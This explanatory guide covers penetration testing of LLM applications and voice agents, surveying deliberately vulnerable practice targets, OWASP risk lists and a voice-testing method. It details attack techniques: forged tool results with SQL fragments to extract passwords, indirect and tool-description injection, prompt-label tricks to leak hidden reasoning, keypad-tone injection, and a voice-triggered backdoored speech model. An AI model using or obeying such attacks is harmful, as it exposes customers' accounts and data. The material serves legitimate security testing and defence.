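# Penetration testing of AI systems before client engagements: practice targets, defensive architecture and vendor evaluation

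## What is a penetration test of an AI system, and how does a voice agent work?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security, within an agreed scope, that ends in a report of findings. Companies have long bought these tests for their websites and networks, and now also buy them for applications that run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such applications include customer-service assistants, tools that search a firm's documents, and voice agents, which hold spoken conversations, often by telephone, and can act through other software. Before an engagement (one contracted test of one client's system), testers can practise on deliberately vulnerable applications, where attacks are harmless and legal. Developers use the same applications to see which protections work, and buyers can compare a vendor's product with one as a known bad example.

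Riley is a fairly typical voice agent for a fictional bank. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) built it for *VAmoS Bench*, which compares voice platforms on one task, customer support for credit cards. Riley can freeze, cancel, activate or replace a card. Its instructions require the caller to give the card's last four digits, then a name and either the address or the phone number on file. Riley may not disclose anything about the account until those details match. An attacker wants it to reveal or change something on a stranger's account anyway.

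### Penetration tests and their relatives

A vulnerability scan is the cheapest of the related exercises. A program checks a system against a catalogue of known weaknesses, such as an outdated version of the database software, and lists the matches. A penetration tester investigates those matches and also looks for weaknesses that aren't in any catalogue. To test Riley, the tester would ring the number, pose as a customer, try to learn the status of somebody else's card, and then report what worked, how often, and how to fix it.

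A red-team exercise starts from an adversary's goal, such as getting a replacement card in another person's name, and the team may take any route the client permits, including through the human staff. The defenders often do not know the exercise is under way, so it also tests whether they notice and respond. In AI, people use "red teaming" more loosely, for almost any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, treats simulated attacks on a model as the security part of AI red teaming. It treats conventional penetration testing as a separate category. Two firms selling "AI red teaming" may therefore be offering quite different work.

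Model safety evaluations test the model apart from any particular product, for example whether it will deceive its user or help someone build a weapon. A good result is little evidence that Riley is secure, because whether a stranger can get Riley to freeze a card depends on Riley's tools and permissions, which these evaluations don't test.

For AI agents, OWASP AI Exchange divides a penetration test into four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure (credentials, gateways, logs), and the messages that agents send each other. It also advises testers to combine attacks on the model with ordinary application testing. A server that offers tools to a model may have a long-known flaw such as SQL injection, in which text that a user types into a form runs as a database command. Testers might never find that flaw just by talking to the agent.

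### What a language model adds to an application

The core of the difference fits in one line. In SpecterOps' *A Gentle Crash Course to LLMs* (2025), a primer from a penetration-testing firm, the text that reaches the model is a sum:

prompt = system text + retrieved text + user text

The system text, or system prompt, contains the operator's standing instructions, such as Riley's rule about verification. The retrieved text comes from documents that the operator cut into chunks and stored in a database, indexed by meaning. When the user asks a question, software finds the chunk closest to it in meaning and pastes it into the prompt. The user text is whatever the person typed or said.

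Tools let the model affect systems outside the conversation. The operator gives the model a list of functions and their inputs, and the model can reply with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in the values. A separate program carries out the request and returns the result, which is added to the prompt as text. SpecterOps points out that each tool opens a new flow of data into existing software, at times nobody can fully predict, so an email tool brings a risk of phishing and a database tool brings a risk of SQL injection.

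All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with a database, where the engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in a query. Programmers can therefore prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, in a parameterised query. An LLM has no such division and only ever predicts the next token. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than other text, which helps, but no mechanism enforces this learned preference.

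Prompt injection exploits this gap. It is input that a model treats as instructions although its source has no authority to give them. SpecterOps describes research that looked for this effect in models' attention heads, the components that weigh which parts of a text matter for the next word. During an injection, certain heads gave less weight to the system text and more to the attacker's instruction. The demonstration used the best-known and crudest type of attack, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not show how often current models follow injected instructions.

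In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and speaks or types the instruction. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction somewhere the system will later read it. In the NCSC's example, a job candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the attack is triggered when a recruiter asks the system to score the CV. Riley is open to both forms. A caller could speak an instruction, or a fraudster could write one into a field of a customer record, which a later lookup would return to the model, perhaps during another person's call. Anyone with a telephone can try a direct injection, while an indirect one requires a way to put text where the system will read it, but can then act with an innocent user's permissions.

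Prompt injection has no general fix. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel told a security conference it remains an "unresolved problem".

### One phone call through a cascade

A cascade chains three models. The first turns speech into text, the second, an LLM, generates the reply and any actions, and the third turns the reply into speech. Suppose a caller rings Riley to report a lost card.

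A call first goes through the telephone network, where a telephony provider accepts it, converts it to a stream of digital audio and passes it on. An attacker controls the sound on the line and how many calls to make. Attackers also control, to some extent, the phone number the operator sees, because callers can falsify it, so caller ID is poor proof of identity. The operator can log the displayed number, the call times and the audio.

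Next, speech-to-text software transcribes the audio, and the system has to judge when the caller has finished. For this judgement, Meyer and colleagues aimed for a threshold of about 800 milliseconds on three of the platforms they compared. An attacker can influence the transcript with ordinary words, mumbled digits, a second voice in the room or sounds crafted to mislead the recogniser. An attacker can also manipulate the timing. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional reading of speech becomes stored state, a plan or a request that software can execute. If a caller pauses, lets the agent start and then changes the request, the correction may arrive too late. The operator can log the transcript with its timings and compare it with the recording to see whether an error began at this stage.

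The agent then adds the transcript to the system prompt and the earlier turns, and the LLM produces either a reply or a tool call. Because the prompt now contains everything the caller has said so far, an attacker can build up pressure over many turns. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that resistance to a single message does not predict resistance over a whole session. The useful record at this stage is the exact prompt, the exact output and the model version.

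Riley's tool call looks up the card by its last four digits and returns the matching record to the prompt. An attacker can influence the values in the request and, with an indirect injection, the text in the record. The model needs the account details to check the caller's answers, so they are in the prompt before the caller is verified, protected only by an instruction not to reveal them. The operator can log the tool's name, the values in the request and the rows the database returned.

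Without that log, nobody can tell what the agent did. Meyer and colleagues note that a transcript can contain the words "your card is frozen" when the agent called no tool, or a proper refusal that came after the agent had disclosed account data. They therefore grade each call on its trace, the full record of what both sides said, which tools the agent called and what those tools returned.

Last, text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud. An attacker can do little to influence this step except through the words the model has chosen, but those words may contain the information the attacker wants. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, agents that correctly refused to act for an unverified caller still said which detail was wrong, which lets an impostor correct one guess at a time. The operator can log both the text and the audio, and should also record where a caller interrupted, since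 the caller may not have heard the whole reply.

### The same call through a speech-to-speech model

A speech-to-speech model takes audio in and gives audio out. The telephone network works as before, and the tools may well be the same, though separate software often runs them. The part between them, where the cascade had a transcript, is different. Meyer and colleagues list two advantages of this design, which are that it shortens delays and keeps acoustic information, such as tone of voice, that text loses.

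That same information gives an attacker more ways to influence the model. A speech-to-speech model receives a background whisper or a tone of panic directly, whereas in a cascade these reach the LLM only if they change the transcript. The operator also has no text to filter before the caller's speech reaches the model. Many services do supply a transcript, but if a separate recogniser produces it, it may not match what the model responded to.

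Xu and colleagues similarly write that a cascade's errors are easier to locate when the operator can see its intermediate outputs, and that an integrated model's decisions are less visible, particularly when the same model also plans and calls tools. Some designs fall between the two. Moshi, for example, is a model that can listen and speak at once, and it produces an internal stream of text alongside its audio. An observer can read this text, but it doesn't show every step that leads to an action.

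The loss matters to a tester, but it is limited. The operator can still record the incoming and outgoing audio and every tool call with its result. Those records are enough to establish whether Riley froze a card or disclosed an address, though it is harder to work out why it did so.

### Why the same attack can work once and fail the next time

Conventional software usually responds the same way to the same input, so a tester who finds a flaw in a login form can usually reproduce it. An LLM assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which SpecterOps compares to rolling a weighted die. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens already picked, so a small difference early in a reply can lead to a completely different reply.

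If an attack works on 5 per cent of attempts, a tester learns almost nothing from one failure. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ, or about 64 per cent for twenty attempts. An attacker who can keep calling back is much more likely to succeed than a tester who tries once. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends that testers report success rates instead of a single pass or fail, and cautions against dismissing a rare result when the harm would be severe.

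Operators can reduce the randomness so that the model nearly always picks the most likely token. This does not make phone calls repeatable, because line noise can alter the transcript, the end-of-turn detector can trigger at a slightly different moment, the caller and the agent can talk over each other, or the supplier may have updated the model between calls.

Meyer and colleagues ran the same 100 scenarios three times on each of eleven voice agents, for a total of 3,300 calls, and measured how often each agent handled the call correctly. The standard error across an agent's three runs ranged from 0.9 to 5.5 percentage points. The highest figure implies that an agent's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, even though nothing was deliberately changed. Only about a third of the scenarios were adversarial, so these figures don't directly measure how much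 attack success varies. The simulated callers also improvised, which must account for some of the variation, though real attackers improvise too.

### The OWASP Top 10 lists

Testers need common names for their findings, and most take them from two OWASP lists. OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, in December 2025. The table shows the lists side by side; entries in the same row share a number but are not necessarily related.

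| No. | LLM applications (2026) | Agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
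| 6 | Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use and cost) | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (leaks of the system prompt and similar text) | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the retrieval database) | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

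According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a vendor of testing software, OWASP's LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, while its agent list covers a model with tools, memory and downstream effects. Both lists apply to Riley. If a caller talks Riley into cancelling a stranger's card, the attack is a prompt injection under the LLM list and a goal hijack under the agent list. If Riley never needed the power to cancel cards, the finding is also excessive agency.

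The order of the LLM list mainly reflects opinion. Respan reports that practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the ranking and a record of 6,639 classified incidents made up the rest. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) also noted. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend heavily against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the counts would also fit a threat that practitioners overrate or that victims seldom recognise. Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. The lists are useful as a vocabulary and a checklist, but less useful for predicting which weakness a particular client is most likely to have.

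The 2026 edition of the OWASP list kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption, so a test report has to give the year along with the number.

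## Which practice targets exist for chatbots and AI agents?

Practice targets, which are applications with deliberate flaws, come from web security, where two older projects set the pattern. One of them, OWASP's *WebGoat*, exists because few people have a complete online shop or bank to attack, and because testers need known flaws to check their scanning tools against. To pass a lesson, the user has to exploit a real weakness. In one lesson, according to the SecTools directory, the user steals fake credit card numbers by SQL injection.

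Ryan Dewhurst wrote the second project, Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA), in 2008, and Robin Wood now maintains it (HackerDNA, *DVWA Tutorial*, 2026). Its exercises have four difficulty levels. In the SQL injection exercise, the lowest level pastes the user's text straight into a database command (DVWA, *security levels*). The medium level escapes special characters but leaves out the quotation marks around the value, so an attack still works. The top level, "Impossible", uses a parameterised query. It is a hardened build, a version whose planted flaws the makers have repaired, and trainees can compare its code line by line with the vulnerable versions.

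Both projects combine flaws the makers planted on purpose, a safe place to run them, and proof that an attack succeeded. DVWA's *Damn Vulnerable Web Application* tells users to install it inside a virtual machine and never on a public server, where attackers would take it over. The proof is often a flag, a secret string that only a successful attack should reveal. Makers of AI targets have copied all three parts, but language models make the proof less reliable and fixes for the flaws harder to supply.

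### The main AI targets

*Free AI Security Labs Update!*, from the offensive security newsletter Executive Offense, lists 71 free labs in its 2026 directory, up from 23 when the directory opened. The labs below cover most of the designs a tester will encounter.

WithSecure Labs' *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* (2023) simulates a bank's chat assistant and has only two flags. AI Security Consortium's *AIGoat* (usually written AI Goat) simulates an online shop with an assistant called Cracky, which runs the open model Mistral on the trainee's own computer. Its labs cover all ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list. In one lab, the assistant repeats false product reviews as fact. In another, a "community" model has a backdoor hidden in its configuration file. SECFORCE's *LLMGoat* has one self-contained challenge for each of the ten OWASP risks.

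In OWASP's *Basileak*, the flaw is in the model itself. BlackUnicorn Security, which first contributed the project, fine-tuned the open model Falcon 7B to give in to twelve kinds of manipulation, such as claims of authority, false urgency and requests to summarise a secret. The model refuses with a stock phrase up to three times and then complies. Lakera's hosted game Gandalf instead has defences that get stricter with each level. *Ready to Hack an LLM?*, a list of recommended exercises from the penetration-testing firm Bishop Fox, includes both Gandalf and its Agent Breaker edition.

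PortSwigger, which makes tools for web testers, connects AI flaws to ordinary web flaws. Its *Web LLM attacks* covers indirect prompt injection and insecure output handling, where an application passes on a model's reply without checking it, so a script in the reply can run in a customer's browser. Study notes by reveng007 list eight labs. The first four mostly target a website's chat assistant, and PortSwigger's lab on excessive agency lets that assistant run any database command. The other four feature an AI scanner that reads a website's content and can follow instructions it finds there. In PortSwigger's lab on destructive actions, the scanner has another user's login, so an attacker's text can make it delete that user's account.

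Two collections cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. An MCP server sends the model a description of each tool, which the model uses to choose among them. Whoever writes a description can hide instructions for the model in it, which is known as tool poisoning. Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's Damn Vulnerable MCP Server has ten challenges. According to Bishop Fox, they include tool poisoning, malicious tools that override legitimate ones, and "rug pulls", in which a tool's definition changes after approval. The fix for rug pulls is to approve one exact version of a tool and require new approval whenever it changes.

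The other collection has nine servers by Riyaz Walikar of the security firm Appsecco. tl;dr sec's *Vulnerable MCP Labs, Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy*, a newsletter issue from January 2026, summarises their flaws, many of which are older types of software flaw now appearing in MCP servers. One server joins file paths carelessly, so a request can reach files outside the intended folder. A "quote of the day" tool runs text as program code.

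OpenA2A's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* (DVAA) is the largest of these projects. Its 19 agents include one with memory that persists between sessions, one that books flights and holds a synthetic wallet, and a pair that pass work to each other. By default, an ordinary program simulates the model's replies, and a live model is optional. OpenA2A also uses the project to promote its own security tools, matching each class of attack with the tool meant to stop it.

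| Target and maker | Edition | What it simulates | Planted flaws | Model | Help with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent (WithSecure Labs) | December 2023, with later updates | Bank assistant | Trust in forged tool results, SQL injection | Live, GPT-4 at first | Separate article by the maker |
| AI Goat (AI Security Consortium) | 17 labs, 9 challenges | Online shop | All ten OWASP risks, 2025 list | Live, Mistral 7B on own computer | Three defence levels |
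| LLMGoat (SECFORCE) | 0.1.0 | Ten separate scenarios | One per OWASP risk | Live, gemma-2, replaceable | Solutions promised |
| Damn Vulnerable AI Agent (OpenA2A) | 0.9.2 | 19 agents | 12 categories, including memory and delegation | Simulated, live optional | Hardened agent and protected twins |
| Damn Vulnerable MCP Server (Ganesan) | 10 challenges | Tool servers | Tool poisoning, shadowing, rug pulls, stolen tokens | The tester connects one | Mainly attack practice |
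| Vulnerable MCP servers (Appsecco) | 9 servers, January 2026 | Tool servers | Unsafe file paths, code execution, hidden instructions | The tester connects one | Mainly attack practice |
| Web LLM and AI scanner labs (PortSwigger) | 8 labs | Websites with a chat assistant or scanner | Excess permissions, indirect injection, unsafe output | Live, hosted | Accompanying course |
| Gandalf (Lakera) | Hosted game | A model behind successive defences | Weak points in each defence | Live, hosted | Players see defences tighten |
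| Basileak (OWASP) | R4 | A model guarding fake secrets | 12 kinds of manipulation | Live, Falcon 7B trained to fail | A lesson with each stage |

Testers type or write their attacks on these targets, though one DVAA agent also reads images. VoiceGoat serves the same purpose for voice agents.

The published counts of agents and labs change quickly, and they differ even between the makers' own pages. OpenA2A advertised 14 agents with version 0.8.2. For version 0.9.2, its tagline gives 17, but the table below it lists 19. AI Goat's project page gives 17 labs, but its table adds up to 21, perhaps because some labs count under two risks. The project's website, AI Security Consortium's *AI Goat*, lists nine labs, and another AI Goat page lists "50+" attack scenarios and eight challenges instead of nine. Anyone who reports a score on one of these targets should therefore record the exact version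 of the code, because a score of 80 per cent on AI Goat could mean several things.

### A forged tool result in a simulated bank

Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent is small enough to follow from start to finish. WithSecure, a security company, adapted it from its challenge at the BSides London conference in 2023. The project has since moved to ReversecLabs, according to SourcePulse's *damn-vulnerable-llm-agent*. The trainee plays a bank customer and chats with an assistant that can look up transactions. One flag is in another customer's transactions, and the other is a user's password.

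The assistant is a ReAct ("reasoning plus action") agent, which works in a loop. If a customer asks for recent transactions, the model first writes a thought, for example that it needs the customer's identity. It then takes an action by calling a tool, and the result is added to the prompt as an observation. The model writes its next thought from the longer prompt, and the loop repeats until it can answer.

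According to Starlog's *Inside the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent*, the agent has only two tools. GetCurrentUser returns the customer's ID number, and GetUserTransactions returns the transactions for whatever ID the model supplies. A legitimate request for transactions therefore takes two passes through the agent's loop, one to get the ID and one to look up the transactions.

The same weakness underlies every prompt injection. Observations appear in the same prompt as the customer's message, and the model cannot reliably tell real observations from forged ones. An attacker can send a message that imitates the first tool call and includes a false result with someone else's number. The identity check then appears complete, so the model moves on to the second tool.

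This differs from persuading a model to break its rules. The system prompt tells the assistant to serve the current customer, and the assistant still follows that instruction, but for the wrong customer. Because the request itself is ordinary, a model trained to refuse suspicious requests may not refuse it.

The first forgery gives the attacker another customer's transactions. For the second flag, the forged result contains a fragment of a database command in place of an ID. The model copies the fragment into its call to GetUserTransactions, the tool pastes it into a query, and the database returns usernames and passwords. WithSecure Labs notes that the model sometimes refuses to copy the odd-looking ID or show the results, so the attacker may also have to forge a reassuring thought.

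Before making the bank, WithSecure's researcher Donato Capitella built an assistant for a fictional bookshop that could refund orders that did not arrive within two weeks. He used the same method to supply false order dates, formatted as a completed lookup, and the agent refunded orders that did not qualify, according to WithSecure's *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents*.

The bank's server already identifies the customer at login, so the fix is for GetUserTransactions to read the customer's ID from that login session and accept none from the model. The attacker can still fool the model, but the tool will return only the attacker's own transactions.

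That change also closes the route to the passwords, because the forged fragment no longer has an input field to pass through. Developers should still switch to a parameterised query, since another tool may later call the same code. A parameterised query alone would protect the passwords but leave every customer's transactions open. The equivalent fix for the bookshop is a refund function that looks up the delivery date itself.

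WithSecure recommends this kind of control, with minimal privileges and decisions kept outside the model, along with human approval for critical operations. It also suggests prompt formats that label each part by its source, but warns that these formats are imperfect. The labels make a forgery less convincing, and if one still succeeds, the session check continues to work.

Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent has no hardened version to compare against. Trainees can collect both flags without asking why the tool accepted another user's ID, so it would help if instructors also had them fix the flaw and repeat the attack.

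### Scripted replies and live models

DVAA's simulated replies are free and the same each time, so a developer can use them to check whether a scanner still finds a flaw after an update, which was one of WebGoat's original purposes. Consistent replies also allow a clean comparison between agents. OpenA2A runs RAGBot beside a twin with identical code and a short list of permitted actions. Both read the same poisoned document and try to send data to an outside address. RAGBot succeeds, but the twin's request is blocked because its list permits only reading documents and replying to the user.

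The comparison shows that the permission check works when an agent has already gone wrong, but not how often a real model would go wrong, because the script settles that in advance. OpenA2A also acknowledges that the check stops only that one outbound action and does not prevent the twin from leaking text in the chat. OpenA2A's published success rates need similar care because they are based on only seven attacks. Its weakest agent, LegacyBot, falls for six of them (86 per cent), and the hardened SecureBot falls for none.

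A live model can respond differently to the same prompt. PortSwigger warns in its lab on indirect injection that even extensively tested solutions may fail, and that users may need to rephrase or try again. This is annoying in a classroom, but it also happens in engagements, where a single failed attempt is little evidence that an attack won't work. A scripted target could teach beginners to try each attack only once.

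Basileak falls between the two. Its replies come from a real model trained to resist briefly and then give in. It can show a newcomer what persistence looks like, but it is not evidence that a commercial model would yield on the fourth attempt. Its scores are easy to misread because a higher score means that the model is *easier* to exploit in the intended way. The project gives version R4 a score of 74.5 out of 100 on 50 prompts.

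Where the model runs also affects confidentiality. PortSwigger collects logs of users' interactions with the AI in its scanner labs, and Lakera compiles the attacks that Gandalf players type into research datasets, so neither is suitable for practice with a client's system prompt or customer records. AI Goat can run without an internet connection, but it needs about 8 gigabytes of free memory and, on a computer without a graphics processor, takes 10 to 30 seconds per reply.

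### Proof, rising defences and chains of flaws

A chatbot's reply is weaker proof of a successful attack than a password stolen from an ordinary website, because a language model can invent a password or claim to have deleted an account when it has done nothing. Good targets therefore check for evidence outside the conversation. PortSwigger's labs typically require trainees to actually delete a user called carlos. OpenA2A runs a small listener to see whether stolen data arrives. AI Goat uses separate code to judge each attempt and then issue a flag unique to that user, so trainees can't copy one from a friend or find it in the source code.

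AI Goat has three defence levels, following DVWA's example. Level 0 has no protection. Level 1 strengthens the system prompt, tries to classify the intent of each message, and filters replies, for example by removing HTML and masking card numbers. Level 2 adds NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's set of input and output checks, which stops most direct attacks. Trainees can repeat the same attack at each level and see where it fails.

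AI Goat is only partly comparable to DVWA. DVWA's top level removes the cause of SQL injection, whereas AI Goat's levels mostly add better instructions and filters around a model that can still be manipulated. Someone who practises only on AI Goat might therefore conclude that security is a matter of adding filters. Filters are part of the answer for some of its flaws, since removing HTML does stop a script from running in a browser. But an assistant that approves refunds without checking needs a check in the refund system. DVAA's twin agents come closer to teaching this than AI Goat's levels do, although the attacks on them are artificial.

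Targets also differ in how many steps an attack requires. LLMGoat presents its ten risks separately, which helps beginners see what causes each one. Other exercises require the attacker to chain several steps together. In PortSwigger's lab on secondary vulnerabilities, the attacker plants text that makes the AI scanner exploit server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets outsiders send requests through a trusted server to machines they can't reach directly. In one of DVAA's five chains, the attacker starts with a compromised software component, steals credentials, and then takes data out of the system.

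Attack chains are closer to client engagements, because a client wants to know what an injection leads to. They also take more patience with a live model. If a chain has three independent steps that each work half the time, the whole attack works about one time in eight. If the attack fails, a tester should find out which step failed before deciding that the system is safe.

### What happens when a stronger model replaces the old one

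Several projects let users change the model, which in some ways creates a new target with the same name. LLMGoat accepts another model file in place of gemma-2, and AI Goat has a setting for changing the model.

A model can be too weak to serve as a practice target. When WithSecure Labs released its banking chatbot, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not use the tools reliably, so the exercise needed GPT-4. The project later added support for other models, but Starlog reports that only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and one smaller model, mistral-nemo, worked well enough. The others often failed to follow the agent loop before anyone could attack it. AI Goat's troubleshooting advice for slow computers is to switch to a smaller model, which may cause the same problem.

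A much stronger model can cause the opposite problem if it resists the attacks the exercise was meant to teach. The software developer Simon Willison writes that Anthropic is making "big claims" about protection against prompt injection. He cites an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 indirect injections on the versions of two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, available in July 2026. But coding tools have safeguards of their own, and a fixed set of attacks provides only weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts after each failure. A bank assistant on a newer model may well withstand the published solutions to Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, but someone with more time might still break it.

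The planted flaw would still be there. GetUserTransactions would still accept any ID and paste it into a query, but the model would supply a bad one less often. If the operator later switched to a cheaper model, or an attacker found a new kind of forgery, the flaw would become exploitable again. A tester who collects no flags therefore can't tell from the conversation alone whether the developers fixed the application or the model only made the flaw harder to reach.

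Two checks can distinguish these cases. The tester can call the tool directly, without the model, and ask for another customer's transactions. Or the tester can replace the model with a short script that always makes the worst possible request, which is roughly what DVAA's simulated agents do. If the data stays protected, the repair is in the application. If either check exposes the data, the application still depends on the model's judgement, even if the model judged well during the test.

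Developers can keep exercises solvable by staying with an older model, as AI Goat does with Mistral 7B, or by training a model to be vulnerable, as with Basileak. However, the attacks that trainees learn this way may no longer work on clients' systems. With hosted exercises such as Gandalf and PortSwigger's labs, the host can change the model without users noticing, so two people who attempt the same level a few months apart may face different models.

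## How does a tester practise on a voice agent?

VoiceGoat is a practice target for spoken attacks. Brian Cardinale, principal security researcher at the testing firm SecureCoders, built it. In his biography for a June 2026 conference talk, *I Called Your AI Agent and It Told Me Everything*, he calls it "the first open-source vulnerable voice AI agent". His claim that it was the first is plausible, since the better-known targets take typed or written attacks.

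The biography does not describe VoiceGoat's architecture, planted flaws or setup, so an instructor should study the code before planning a course around it. For example, students would learn different things about transcription from a cascade than from a speech-to-speech model. The instructor should also check how the target shows that an attack succeeded. Flags for text chatbots are often strings of random characters, which text-to-speech software reads out badly and the tester's speech recogniser may mishear. A voice target needs flags made of ordinary words or digits, or a server log that shows what the attacker reached.

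Cardinale's talks suggest which weaknesses he looks for. In *Cage the Confused Deputy*, a conference session on defending voice agents, Cardinale (2026) promised controls against manipulated transcripts, drift from the agent's goal, misuse of tools, leaks through document retrieval and disclosure of the system prompt. He judges each control by asking "would this survive a fully compromised LLM?" Developers can answer that by replacing the model with a worst-case script, as they would on a text target. Testers will usually want to keep the model, because much of their work is finding out what to say, and how to say it, to mislead it.

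### TEAPOT

Cardinale's method for testing voice agents, TEAPOT, came out of an engagement in which SecureCoders had to test a system whose only interface was voice. Cardinale (2026) describes the work in *Teapot*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News. His team built a test harness, which is software that runs test conversations automatically and records the results. He says this was easier than deciding what each call should try to achieve and planning repeatable attacks that together covered the whole system.

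TEAPOT has six phases: transcription, exploration, attack surface, prompt injection, output and tool abuse. Cardinale's post doesn't name the phases; the list comes from an automatic summary that the site HN Showcase placed above it. The list is probably right, because the initials spell TEAPOT and a reader in the forum discussion refers to "Phase 1 (Transcription Analysis)". The description below applies the six names to Riley, the fictional bank's agent, and Cardinale's own instructions may differ in detail.

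In the transcription phase, the tester checks how the agent transcribes speech. Names, card digits and similar-sounding words are good test phrases because Riley may read them back. Without this step, a tester can easily mistake a transcription error for a refusal. In the exploration phase, the tester behaves like an ordinary customer to learn what Riley will do, what it declines, and when it passes a caller to a human. The tester then maps the attack surface by listing every way an outsider's words can reach the model, including the fields of a customer record, and every action the model can trigger.

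The tester tries prompt injection only after this, repeating each attempt. In the output phase, the tester checks what Riley reveals in speech, such as its system prompt, a stranger's address, or a hint about which security answer was wrong. Tool abuse is the most serious phase because the tester tries to make Riley freeze or replace somebody else's card. The tester then checks the bank's records to see whether it did.

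One of Cardinale's examples shows why he found test goals difficult to write. A system prompt had forbidden the agent to share its reasoning under one label, so he suggested asking for it under another. The developers had meant to keep the reasoning private, but their prompt banned only one name for it. The fix is to strip the reasoning from the model's reply before it reaches text-to-speech, so that no wording can bring it out. A tester with a fixed list of attacks would find this flaw only if the list included the right label, whereas a tester with the goal "get the agent to reveal its reasoning" would keep trying labels.

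A forum reader asked whether the method's transcription phase still made sense for speech-to-speech models. Cardinale, who posts as xmhatx, replied that he had started from a speech-to-speech system. He agreed that the documentation should separate speech-to-speech systems from those that transcribe first, and planned to add advice on how a caller can tell which type they have reached.

### What changes when the attack has to be spoken

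A typed attack arrives exactly as the tester wrote it, but a speech recogniser may mishear a spoken one, and the errors add up quickly over a string of digits. If a recogniser gets each digit right 97 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four digits of a card number right in about 89 per cent of calls and a ten-digit phone number right in about 74 per cent. Some of Riley's apparent refusals would therefore be failed lookups, which the tester can identify on a practice target by reading the transcript on the server. An attacker can also tamper with the recogniser itself. *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a speech model with a hidden backdoor that produces a false transcript when it hears one particular voice.

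A tester can also attack a voice agent through keypad tones. A telephone sends each key press as a pair of tones, known as DTMF, and Cardinale includes DTMF injection among the attacks specific to voice. Telephony software often decodes the tones itself, so the digits can reach the agent without going through the speech recogniser or any filter on its transcript. A tester can send digits the agent didn't ask for, or too many digits, and see how it responds. Flaws here usually arise because developers assume that keypad input must be harmless if it contains only numbers, and the agent may look up the wrong account as a result. To fix this, developers should accept digits only when the agent has requested them, and check them as they would a field on a web form.

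Callers can also interrupt a voice agent, which chatbot users can't do in quite the same way. A tester might cut in while Riley is confirming a request, change the card number, and see which card it freezes. This is useful practice only if the target handles ordinary interruptions properly. Most starter code for voice agents does not, according to *Building an Inbound Voice Agent with Twilio and Deepgram* (Weathers, 2026), a guide to a sample agent from the speech-technology company Deepgram. The sample answers telephone calls, handles interruptions, tries to distinguish a pause from the end of a caller's turn, and connects to a backend. It would be a reasonable base for a home-made target, and a tester could add invented customers and a few planted flaws.

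Tone of voice matters most with speech-to-speech models. xmhatx writes that in tests of these systems, soft-spoken and unsure requests often worked better than authoritative ones, and background noise or a remark to someone else in the room could affect what the model understood. This goes against the usual picture of a con artist impersonating a manager. Meyer and colleagues did find that voice agents correctly handled 32 of 33 calls from a supposed bank employee, but they did not test the same request in a hesitant voice, and Cardinale gives no counts.

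A practice target would be a good place to measure the effect. The tester could use identical words in both deliveries and alternate between them, so that a change in the system affects both equally. By the usual statistical standards, the tester needs about 200 calls for each delivery to distinguish reliably between an attack that works 10 per cent of the time and one that works 20 per cent of the time.

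Repeating an attack dozens of times is easy with a text chatbot but slow and expensive by telephone. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time, a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. At four minutes a call, that takes almost four hours, and testing ten such attacks would take about 39 hours. Software can save time by placing several calls at once, but this doesn't reduce the bill, and the client's line may not have enough capacity for both the test calls and real customers.

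A tester can save calls by stopping early when an attack seems unlikely to work. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a testing framework that first learns what an agent can do, concentrates on the more promising attacks, applies stopping rules, and reports how many conversations the test took in total. If an attack works on 5 per cent of calls, a rule that abandons it after ten failures would miss it about 60 per cent of the time. That risk may be acceptable for a harmless leak, but the tester should keep calling if the attack could lead to a password reset.

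### How a test harness makes a call

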